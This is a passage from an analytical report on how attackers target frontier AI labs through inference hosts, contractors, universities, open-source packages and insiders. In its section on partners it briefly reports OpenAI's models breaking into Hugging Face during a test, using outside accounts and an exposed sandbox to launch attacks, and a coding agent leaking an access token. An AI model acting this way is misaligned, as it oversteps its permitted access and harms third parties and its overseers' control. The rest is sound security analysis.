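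Attackers were stealing data from three hosts, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. At the host with the largest theft, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the system. In the other two breaches, some stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, under which a host is not supposed to store the text. Moore comments that this kind of setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

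Some people could read prompts without breaking into a system. On one marketplace, which sends requests to the seller offering the lowest price, some sellers turned on logging and kept what came through. One person on a home connection in France manually entered passwords from two of the prompts.

The case most relevant to states involved a Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name. Its systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The same thing happened with prompts sent through American hosts that resell the lab's models. One link turned up in an office chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes (Cornelißen 2026, in *Dragos*). Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so somebody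 must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

This is evidence that a lab kept prompts which customers had asked it not to keep, but not that it was spying for the Chinese government. There are more mundane explanations. The Chinese company MiniMax, for instance, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax has since disabled this where it found it, and that it saw no sign of prompts reaching third parties. Dragos hasn't named the lab, so the notice may or may not concern the same case.

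### What the hosts admitted

The router company OpenRouter responded to the findings in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), where it announced that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each a single model at a single host. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed hosts are the three that attackers broke into.

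Three hosts disclosed their own incidents, which Cornelißen summarises. At Together AI, an AI coding agent put an access token into a public code repository, and somebody used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the samples included five of the researchers' decoys. Phala, which markets confidential computing, had put a server into use without its full protections. An attacker who took it over could read requests for up to 18 days. A routing error at Novita sent some requests to MiniMax's own service instead of keeping them where customers expected.

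These are ordinary mistakes, similar to those Wiz found at AI startups, but a mistake by a host can expose all its customers.

### How far the Dragos test reaches

Dragos hasn't said how many hosts it tested, so nobody can calculate a rate from the three breaches. It also sells security products and so has an interest in reporting threats, but a stranger's use of the bait is hard to dismiss. The attackers mostly behaved like criminals looking for cloud accounts to exploit. They tested the stolen keys and tried to create new users and switch on AI models that the account's owner would have paid for.

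The method also misses spies who read prompts for their content and don't try the keys. If a thief copies 1% of requests at random and tries half of the keys in them, a customer who plants 200 keys has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one used (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), but no number of planted keys would reveal a spy who tries none. The three breaches Dragos found are therefore a minimum, and the ones it couldn't see might be more important for national security.

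The test also didn't involve a frontier lab's weights, and no lab would send Heron's weights through a router. But a twelve-person supplier might well paste one of Heron's rubrics into a cheap model to tidy the wording, and the rubric could then pass through three companies the lab has never heard of. The supplier could avoid most of this risk by sending confidential text directly to one host the lab has approved, at a somewhat higher price.

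Attackers can also use outside accounts as a base for attacking someone else. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI (2026) says they used four accounts on four outside services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. Claims Journal reports that they also launched attacks from a sandbox, an isolated test machine, at the cloud company Modal. A customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet. Modal says its own platform wasn't compromised. This was another accident, but a human attacker could use a carelessly configured account in the same way, so that the traffic seems to come from an innocent company.

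### When the partner is stronger than the lab

Not every partner is a softer target than the labs. The biggest clouds can spread the fixed costs of security over more customers than anyone else. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, probably more people than OpenAI and Anthropic employ in total. Amazon and Google design their own security chips. The labs are young companies that have grown very fast, and the reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Moving weights from such a lab's own servers to a well-run large cloud might make them safer.

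Size doesn't guarantee good security, though. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, partly because it had paid for more detailed logs.

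That case also shows why a state might attack a well-defended partner. One key opened many customers' mailboxes, so the hackers could justify far more effort than any single mailbox was worth. A cloud that stores the weights of several frontier labs could justify similar effort. In the earlier formula, *p* is low and *C* is high, but *V* may be large enough to make up for both.

A lab can rely less on its cloud provider's vigilance by holding its own encryption keys and buying the detailed logs, but it also needs somebody to read the logs. Smaller hosts and evaluators can't match the large cloud providers' spending, but some of the failures in 2026 would have been cheap to prevent. Irregular could have tested for an open internet connection before each exercise, and Phala could have refused to put a server into use until someone had checked its protections.

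## How exposed are university AI groups?

A university AI group publishes most of its results, so a foreign competitor can get them free by waiting a few months. The group keeps back mainly drafts, logins and knowledge of people, which it usually guards less carefully than a company would. The best-documented recent attacks on universities hit physics, engineering, medical and defence research, although hackers in one campaign also searched for material on AI.

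### What an open group keeps back

Suppose one of the two groups that study shared memory for AI agents has fifteen members and an unpublished method that Heron's lab would like to use. The group plans to post the paper in four months. Someone who steals the draft gains a lead of at most four months, less than the seven months to two years estimated earlier for a very good lab secret. A joint project with the lab is more sensitive, because the lab may ask the group to leave details out of the paper, and a professor who advises the lab every week knows which of the group's ideas the lab adopted.

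University groups also share their drafts before publication when they submit them to AI conferences, which collect thousands of unpublished papers and send each to several volunteer reviewers, any of whom could copy it. In November 2025, a bug at OpenReview, the site that runs peer review for several major AI conferences, let outsiders look up the names of anonymous authors and reviewers. The bug didn't reveal secret methods, but knowing who reviews whose work would help a spy decide whom to befriend.

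University AI groups often keep their code and trained models on a computing cluster shared with the rest of the university. In May 2020 intruders used stolen logins to move between academic supercomputers in several European countries, and Edinburgh's ARCHER machine was closed to users for more than a week. At some sites the intruders mined cryptocurrency. A spy with the same access could have copied any files that other users had left readable.

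Some groups also get models early. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to its o3 models before release. A university group accepted into such a program has some of the same access as an outside evaluator, but probably has no security staff.

A university group's students may be the most lasting asset. A doctoral student who will join Heron's lab in January knows few of the lab's secrets now. A recruiter who befriends her this autumn doesn't have to get past the lab's security team, and may look like an old friend by the time the lab vets her.

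The Star's *Chinese spies at Stanford?* (2025) quotes Dennis Wilder, formerly of the CIA, who doubts that open campuses offer much intelligence value and thinks chasing students distracts from more dangerous targets. He is probably right about research that university groups will publish anyway. His argument is weaker for logins, joint projects and people about to change jobs.

### Why nobody is guarding the group

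Universities build their networks for people who come and go. Students bring their own laptops, visitors need access for two weeks, and collaborators log in from other countries. In a group of fifteen whose members stay three years on average, five leave each year. If their accounts stay open for two years after they leave, ten former members can still log in.

Shared machines make the problem larger. Suppose a cluster has 2,000 accounts, each with a 0.5% yearly chance that somebody steals its password. The chance of at least one theft in a year is over 99.9%, so the cluster's managers should assume that an intruder is already inside. If only the group's fifteen accounts can open its project folder, the yearly chance that a stolen password gives access to the folder is about 7%.

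Many departments run some of their own computers, and the central security team may not know about machines such as an old mail server in a physics building. A university may employ a good security officer, but that officer serves 30,000 people. Within an AI group, security falls to the professor, whose career depends on papers and grants, or to whichever student is best with computers.

### Why company vetting fits badly

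A frontier lab can check candidates' histories, limit employees to one project and monitor their laptops. But a university admits students on academic merit, and its academics expect to choose their collaborators and publish without asking permission. Much of the work happens in conversations between groups, so restricting each project to its own group would undermine the university's purpose.

Discrimination law further limits how universities can screen people. America's Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and forbids universities with federal funding to discriminate against students in the same way. Britain's Equality Act counts nationality as part of race. Companies must obey these laws too, but they can more easily tie a check to the duties of one sensitive job. A university can ask everyone for references and a list of outside funding, but it can't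 simply turn away Chinese applicants because some might face pressure from their government.

Secrecy can also create legal problems. American export controls generally exempt research that a university intends to publish. A group that accepts a lab's conditions on what it may publish can lose that exemption and may need a government licence before some foreign members can see the controlled technology. A secrecy clause meant to protect Heron could therefore force the group to restrict its students' access by nationality.

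### How often universities report breaches

The education findings of DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) rest on telephone interviews with 49 British universities and other higher education institutions between August and December 2025. All but one had identified a breach or attack in the previous year. The comparison with businesses is less flattering to the businesses than that figure suggests:

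| | Universities | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack | 98% | 43% | 69% |
| Senior person responsible for cyber security | 100% | 31% | 68% |
| Acted on all ten steps in government guidance | 45% | 3% | 30% |

The 98% figure is poor evidence that universities are easy to steal from. Universities do more about security than even large businesses, at least centrally, which probably helps them notice more attacks. The figure also includes institutions that received only phishing emails, and 96% of the universities and colleges that reported any attack had received such emails.

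The samples are too small to show that the rise from 91% to 98% in a year is a real deterioration. The first figure is 29 of 32 institutions and the second is 48 of 49. DSIT advises treating changes between years as indicative only, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Education Sector Faces Surge in Cyber Breaches Despite Stable National Threat Levels* presents the rise as a deterioration.

The figures on insiders are more worrying. Among the 77 universities and further education colleges that had identified an attack, 29% reported that staff had got into files or networks without permission, and 23% reported the same of students. The figures for businesses were 2% for staff and 0% for students. The survey didn't establish how many of these people were spying and how many were curious or careless.

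Interviews with six of the higher education institutions help explain how a university can have good policies but weak defences. One had closed about 150,000 unused alumni accounts after attackers exploited some of them. At another, the security team had shrunk from five people to one, who knew the university should be installing more software updates but had nobody to do it. These findings are not specific to AI groups.

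### A flaw in the department's email

In May 2026, a group of hackers began attacking physics and engineering departments at American and Canadian universities, according to Proofpoint's *One Email Closer to the Edge*. They looked for unpatched software such as Roundcube, a free program for reading email in a web browser. Some university departments run their own copy.

The emails looked like marketing. Opening one in a vulnerable copy of Roundcube ran a hidden program, even if the user didn't click a link. The program stole passwords, two-factor login material and the cookies that keep a user logged in, then used a second flaw to install a back door on the mail server. Both flaws were already public, with catalogue numbers from 2024 and 2025, so an up-to-date server would have resisted this attack.

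Proofpoint, a security company, thinks the hackers wanted the server mainly as a way into the rest of the network. It also thinks they are probably a China-aligned espionage group, because they shared a covert network with other such groups, used a back door popular with Chinese hackers and left traces of Chinese in their emails. This evidence is reasonable but circumstantial, and anyone can download the back door. CyberScoop's *Suspected Chinese espionage group used a Roundcube exploit chain* reports that the researchers thought the campaign was probably continuing.

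The targets were people who had national security ties or studied astrophysics and particle physics. Proofpoint doesn't mention AI groups, but an intruder on a university's network might be able to reach a cluster that AI researchers share with physicists.

A hacking campaign that Google uncovered is more directly relevant. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports that hackers stole data from academic, medical and military research institutions for more than a year before anyone detected them. Between September 2023 and November 2025, they looked for information on AI, among other subjects. SecurityWeek explains that they used an email feature meant for checking messages against an organisation's rules to send themselves emails on chosen topics. The rules show which topics interested the hackers but don't show what they obtained. Since most of the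 other topics concerned defence and diplomacy, the hackers may have wanted information about military uses of AI more than about training methods.

Spies can sometimes get research code just by asking for it. UT Austin's *When 'Hello from a Colleague' Is an Act of Espionage* (2026) describes how Song Wu, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned aerospace company, posed as a colleague of American researchers from 2017 to 2021 and asked them for software and source code, which many sent. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* reports a similar trick against people who work on AI. Academics share code all the time, and a university that made them stop would lose a lot of science, but a call to the colleague's known number would have exposed Song's fraud.

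### Research that a spy service paid for

A state can also fund the research it wants. On 30 September 2026, MI5 warned that more than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects funded by the China General Technology Research Institute. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports MI5's view that the institute exists mainly to fund research that improves spying by China's Ministry of State Security. The topics included AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding messages. China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

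MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) adds that some may not have known who was paying. The public alert changed their legal position by making it much harder to plead ignorance. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person commits an offence by doing something likely to help a foreign intelligence service if they know, or reasonably ought to know, that it is likely to do so.

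Checking may still be difficult. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) reports that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that universities struggle to trace the original source of a foreign partner's money. A British group may have an agreement with a Chinese university without ever seeing the contract behind it.

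The alert is an official judgement, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind it. If it is accurate, it shows Chinese intelligence using British AI expertise, but it doesn't show theft of a frontier lab's secrets through a university.

### The Stanford investigation

In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made a much broader accusation. Its article *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* concluded that the Chinese Communist Party was running a "widespread intelligence-gathering campaign" at the university. Between July 2024 and April 2025, its reporters interviewed more than a dozen professors, students and outside experts, most of them anonymously, and looked for corroboration in public records and further interviews.

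According to these sources, China wanted know-how, especially in AI and robotics: methods, software, how a laboratory organises its work, and who collaborates with whom. One Chinese student said that many Chinese nationals had handlers who wanted to know what was happening at Stanford. Experts told the paper that students on Chinese government scholarships had to report regularly on their research, and that officials could pressure the students' relatives at home.

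Its most detailed case concerned "Charles Chen", who had posed online as a Stanford student for years. He pressed a student to visit Beijing and offered to pay for her travel. Experts who helped her thought he was probably an agent of the Ministry of State Security. But he had no connection with Stanford, and his targets were nearly all women studying China, not AI researchers.

In its *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025), Stanford University promised to look into the reports and said it had contacted federal law enforcement. It also stressed that it does no secret research and asked readers to distinguish the Chinese Communist Party from Chinese and Chinese-American people on campus.

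Critics objected mainly to the article's evidence. The Star notes that the article described no concrete operation by a current student or member of staff. The article cited Chen Song, a visiting researcher whom prosecutors accused of hiding her links to the Chinese military, but omitted that the case against her had been dismissed. Rosie Levine of the US-China Education Trust, which supports academic exchanges, feared that such articles would make ordinary Chinese students targets.

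Larry Diamond, Matt Pottinger and Matthew Turpin, three experts who take the threat very seriously, warned against applying the word "espionage" too broadly. Their letter in The Stanford Review, *How Universities Should Respond to Chinese Government Interference*, also thanked the students for raising the problem. Turpin had been one of the few named sources for the investigation.

Anonymous interviews are a sensible way to hear from people who fear for their families, and several accounts of pressure on students are credible. But such interviews can't establish how many students pass on information or whether any of it was secret. A student who tells an official about research her group will present next month may have been coerced without giving away anything valuable.

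### Which rules apply now

The United States, Britain and Canada all try to make universities more careful, in quite different ways:

| Country | Who must do what | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (NSPM-33) | Universities with over $50 million a year in federal research money must certify a security programme; senior researchers disclose outside support and take training | No; the duties apply across subjects |
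| United Kingdom (Trusted Research) | Academics, university leaders and funders get advice on partners, data and travel; some funders make it a condition | Not the main focus; separate visa checks cover AI research |
| Canada (sensitive research policy) | Applicants for federal grants in listed fields must attest that they have no link to listed foreign institutions | Yes, as one of 11 fields |

NSPM-33 is a presidential memorandum issued in January 2021. The White House science office (OSTP, 2024) issued guidelines for the memorandum's security programmes. UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies* says these programmes cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, general training and, where relevant, export control training.

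The guidelines left each funding agency to set its own start date. BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* explains that universities therefore face a separate 18-month period for each agency, and that a false certification can expose them to penalties under the False Claims Act. When COGR, an association of research universities, reviewed progress in autumn 2025, the cybersecurity standards, which are the part most relevant to an attack like the one on Roundcube, were still pending.

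Other requirements already apply. The National Science Foundation bars people in what it calls malign foreign talent recruitment programmes from senior roles on its grants, and universities must report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from countries of concern, according to the University of Michigan. The National Institutes of Health requires security training for grant applications due on or after 25 May 2026, according to the University of Maine's *Training for Research Security*. AAU, another university association, describes a stricter rule that denies universities defence funding for basic research with listed foreign institutions.

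Trusted Research is advice rather than law, published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and MI5's protective security arm. NCSC's *Protecting the UK's thriving Research and Innovation sector* offers separate versions for academics, senior leaders and industry. University spin-outs get different guidance, called Secure Innovation. Funders can give Trusted Research more force. *Secure Innovation & Trusted Research Guidance*, from the British research agency ARIA, tells universities the agency funds to review and implement it.

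Many foreign postgraduates and researchers must get clearance from Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme before working in sensitive subjects, including AI. In a 2022 speech, the head of MI5 said that more than 50 students linked to the Chinese military had left after the government tightened the scheme.

Canada's policy, in force since May 2024, is the most specific. It applies to projects that aim to advance a listed technology, not to those that only use one. The government won't fund such a project if anyone the grant supports has a current link to one of about 100 listed institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Researchers can become eligible by ending the link, and nationality alone doesn't count against them.

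Most of these checks begin when someone applies for public money. A project that Heron's lab pays for directly may never trigger them, and a conference dinner or a student's job offer will not either.

### The China Initiative and its costs

Many academics believe that such measures cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin and that the harm to science outweighs the protection they provide. They point to the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department started in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Under the initiative, the department increasingly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions.

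MIT Technology Review counted 77 China Initiative cases in 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted, though some were abroad and other cases were unfinished. Several cases against academics collapsed. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, a year after his arrest, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. But prosecutors did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese ties.

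The Biden administration ended the initiative in early 2022, saying it had created a "harmful perception" of bias. ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* cites a US National Academies finding that ending it reduced but did not eliminate the chilling effect on Asian-American students and staff.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States. Some 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The paper also estimated from publication records that departures of such scientists rose by about 75% after the China Initiative began. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the pandemic and better jobs in China probably explain some of the departures. Ruixue Jia and colleagues made a stronger comparison,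 finding that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had collaborators in China became less productive than similar scientists with collaborators elsewhere.

Losing researchers makes it harder for a country to stay ahead. Jessica Chen Weiss, a professor of China studies quoted by The Star, says that more than 90% of Chinese-born doctoral students in science and engineering stay in the United States. At that rate, a ban that kept out 1,000 of them would deprive the country of over 900 future researchers. Staying doesn't prove that someone is harmless, and the Stanford interviews don't establish how many students pass on information. Asian American Scholar Forum's *AASF Stands with Over 1000 University Faculty & 6 Nobel Laureates* (2025) describes a letter in which 1,007 academics, including six Nobel laureates, opposed a revival of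 the initiative, partly because of the loss of talent. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist who helped write the letter, thinks such policies may do more harm than the thefts they are meant to prevent.

Suspicion can also weaken security directly. ChinaFile reports that Freedom House found the FBI's role in the initiative made Chinese students warier of telling the police about threats from Chinese officials. Those students are the most likely to be approached, and a university needs them to report it when they are.

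Supporters of research security reply that the threat remains even though prosecutors handled it badly. Diamond, Pottinger and Turpin argue for both vigilance and investment in talent, partly because Chinese students are themselves victims of coercion. The newer rules also mostly concern conduct, such as hiding a foreign contract. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, notes that agencies must apply them without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin, and found that five large agencies had applied the safeguards to varying degrees. However, Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) objected to the proposed SAFE Research Act because its unclear definitions could allow biased enforcement.

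The reply works for rules about disclosure and military ties, but much less well for bans based on nationality. Screening students by nationality would not have stopped the Roundcube hackers, who never enrolled, or Song Wu, who only pretended to be a colleague. Updating the mail server and closing old accounts would make such attacks harder without casting suspicion on anyone in the group.

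## Do adversaries really choose the weaker link?

Attackers have broken into contractors, hosting companies and universities, but this doesn't show that they went there because the labs were too hard to breach. Attackers who try every target they can find will get into the poorly defended ones without having singled them out.

People who say that adversaries choose the weaker link may mean only that suppliers and universities are easier to steal from than labs. The stronger claim is that someone who wants a lab's secrets compares the possible targets and chooses a supplier because its defences are weaker. Good evidence for the stronger claim would be that an attacker had a list of one lab's suppliers, that an attacker searched a supplier's stolen files for the lab's project names, or that attacks shifted from labs to suppliers after the labs improved their security.

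### When the contractor is the better bet

Without the damage from exposure, the earlier formula for the attacker's expected gain is the chance of success times the value of the information, minus the cost. With invented numbers:

| Target | Chance of success | Value | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.05 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Contractor with useful information | 0.5 | 15 | 1 | 6.5 |
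| Contractor with less useful information | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The contractor is ten times easier to steal from in both cases, but in the last row the lab is still the better target. The two are equally attractive when the contractor's information is worth 6, since 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2. So the claim depends on whether a contractor's files are worth more than about 6% of what the lab holds. Outsiders can't measure that share, as was clear from the argument over the value of Mercor's data.

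A contractor with worthless files can still be worth attacking if a login found there would raise the chance of stealing from the lab from 5% to 10%. The attack on the contractor then adds 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 to the expected gain and costs 1.

A rich state with enough hackers would attack both the lab and the contractor with useful information, because each attack has a positive expected return. If the information doesn't overlap, the state would expect to gain 8.5 in total. A criminal group that can run only one operation has to choose between them. The stronger claim therefore fits criminals and poorer states better than it fits China or Russia, unless both attacks need the same few specialists.

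### One secret in eleven places

Suppose a lab has a 2% yearly chance of losing a secret, and ten suppliers that also hold it have a 10% chance each. The chance that it leaks somewhere is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 66%. Perfect security at the lab would lower this only to 65%. Halving every supplier's risk would lower it to about 41%, and giving the secret to five suppliers instead of ten would lower it to about 42%.

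This assumes the leaks are independent and every supplier holds the whole secret. Suppliers often use the same software, so they can fail on the same day. If all ten always failed together, the chance of a leak would be only about 12%. If each supplier held a different tenth of the secret, a thief who got into one would get only that tenth. A leaked secret also may not reach anyone who can use it.

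In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian studied incentives in systems whose security depends on the least careful participant, as a city wall is only as good as its lowest stretch. He showed that the participant with the least to gain from security, relative to its cost, sets the level for everyone, because the others gain nothing by being more careful. Such systems also become less reliable as more participants join. A lab's position differs slightly because it also has secrets it shares with nobody, so it still has reason to protect itself.

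The 66% figure comes from all eleven organisations being at risk at once, whether from spies, criminals or careless employees. A spy who attacked only one of the ten suppliers would succeed just 10% of the time in this example. One would therefore expect frequent leaks at suppliers even if no attacker ever compared targets.

### What state-linked hackers were looking for

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the most relevant recent campaign by state-linked hackers. Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and considers it China-aligned. The group has tried to steal logins from think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026).

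In July 2026 the group began emailing AI policy specialists while posing as real experts, including Lynne Parker, a former White House science official. One email invited the recipient to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that didn't exist. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake Microsoft login page, which passed whatever they typed to the real site. So the password and one-time code worked, and the hackers kept the login cookie. In February the group had also posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026).

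These organisations are softer targets than Anthropic, and the hackers used Anthropic's name without attacking the company. But the campaign is weak evidence that adversaries choose targets because they are softer. It was aimed at fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint thinks the hackers wanted to learn how America makes AI policy rather than steal technology. A think tank may be the best place to learn that, and the hackers would have had little reason to look for it on a lab's training servers.

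An older campaign looks more like a search for weaker targets around the labs. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes a May 2024 email campaign against American AI experts in universities, private companies and government. The emails carried SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. But there seem to have been fewer than ten targets, all directly connected to one leading AI organisation.

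That organisation was OpenAI. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) confirms that the hackers emailed the company's employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment showed a list of error messages while it installed malware. OpenAI's filters kept the emails out of work inboxes, but the company learned of the campaign from an outside source. The hackers had also written to employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters don't normally cover. So the hackers did try a weaker link, but as part of an attack on the lab's own staff.

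Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. It found language traces that pointed to Chinese speakers but had no other intelligence to strengthen the attribution. OpenAI was more confident and called the group a suspected China-based adversary.

### A worm in free software

Criminal attacks are clearer cases of reaching an AI lab through another organization's weakness. On 11 May 2026, a worm (a self-spreading program) called Mini Shai-Hulud got into TanStack, a collection of free libraries for building web applications. According to VentureBeat (2026), the attack didn't require anyone's password.

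GitHub can run programs automatically when a stranger proposes a change to a project. A mistake in TanStack's settings let the stranger's code run with the project's privileges, and the code put malicious files in a cache that later runs would reuse. When TanStack's release system used the cache, the malicious code copied a temporary token from that system's memory. The token proves to npm, the public site for JavaScript libraries, that a release comes from TanStack. The worm then published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. All had valid certificates of origin because they came from TanStack's release system.

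The security company StepSecurity detected the attack within 20 minutes, but within hours the worm had reached more than 160 other packages, as well as companies including the French AI developer Mistral. Two days later OpenAI confirmed that attackers had compromised two employees' devices and taken credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI had been tightening security on its systems after an attack through Axios, another free library, but these two devices didn't yet have the new settings. OpenAI also had to replace the certificates that identify its Mac programs as genuine.

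This is good evidence that a small project's mistake can get an attacker into a frontier lab, but the worm spread to whatever it could reach, so it is weak evidence that the attacker was looking for a way into OpenAI. Wiz attributes the worm with high confidence to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack that led to the breach at Mercor. Such a group has reason to pick a popular package because it will reach many victims. The group can choose among them later, when it decides which stolen credentials to use or sell. A state could then buy a lab's credentials, but there is no public evidence that one did.

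VentureBeat counts three attacks by adversaries and one accident in 50 days. That overstates the number of attacks, because one of the three was a flaw in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex that a security researcher found and OpenAI fixed.

### How common are breaches through suppliers?

Third parties were involved in 48% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The share had already doubled from 15% to 30% in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The 2026 report's data end in November 2025, so they exclude the 2026 incidents at AI companies.

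Verizon defines third-party involvement very broadly. According to jcmunera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the definition covers attacks through a supplier's product, thefts of data that a supplier stores, and intrusions through a supplier's connection to its customer. A breach can therefore count as third-party even if hackers attacked the company directly by exploiting a flaw in its firewall. Hackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, which may explain part of the rise in the third-party figure.

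Verizon has no separate figures for AI companies, but it does compare industries:

| Industry | Breaches involving a third party | Breaches with an espionage motive |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 61% | 15% |
| Education | 40% | 21% |
| Finance and insurance | 34% | 3% |
| Healthcare | 32% | 2% |

The two industries with the most spying also have the most third-party breaches, as you would expect if spies preferred to go through suppliers. But four industries are too few to show a pattern, and the spying and the third-party breaches may be separate incidents. In education, for example, the 21% and the 40% needn't overlap at all. Verizon also warns that reporting rules and sample sizes differ between industries.

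The figures on repairs are better evidence of opportunity, as they suggest that an attacker looking for a poorly secured supplier would probably find one. Only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months.

### Thefts from the labs themselves

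An employee committed the best-proven theft of a frontier lab's AI secrets. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began stealing confidential files three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he took thousands of pages. Prosecutors said the pages described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models.

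In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. A court has since sentenced him to prison, according to Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. The United States has imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

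Ding already had a Google login, so he didn't need to go through a supplier. But his case doesn't prove that a state chose the lab. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the evidence showed the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It is rather worrying that such a thief could take thousands of pages from one of the world's richest technology companies.

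A case at OpenAI may involve a state more directly. In October 2026 prosecutors accused a former engineer of secretly installing a recording device in a conference room (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). He also allegedly uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). Prosecutors say he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). In November a court was due to release him on a $1 million bond (Compton, *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed*, 2026). Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations.

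If they are true, a state would have good reason to want someone inside the lab, because executives discuss plans that no supplier knows and an employee can bypass most of the defences. In the earlier example, if an insider raises the chance of stealing from the lab from 5% to 40%, the expected gain rises from 2 to 37, far more than from any contractor. The people who apply to Anthropic under false identities could want the same access, though many may only want the wages, as most of the North Korean workers at startups seem to.

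Labs also leak information through their own mistakes. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published 513,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, including the system that coordinates several agents. VentureBeat reports that this was the second such leak in 13 months.

The cheapest method is distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which copies some of a model's abilities without a break-in or access to its weights or the lab's training methods. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic is right, the softest target these companies found was the lab's own product. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

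### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. None of the 2026 cases above is a confirmed weight theft either. The worm took credentials from OpenAI, and the engineer there allegedly took files and recordings. However, labs may have failed to notice a theft or chosen not to disclose one.

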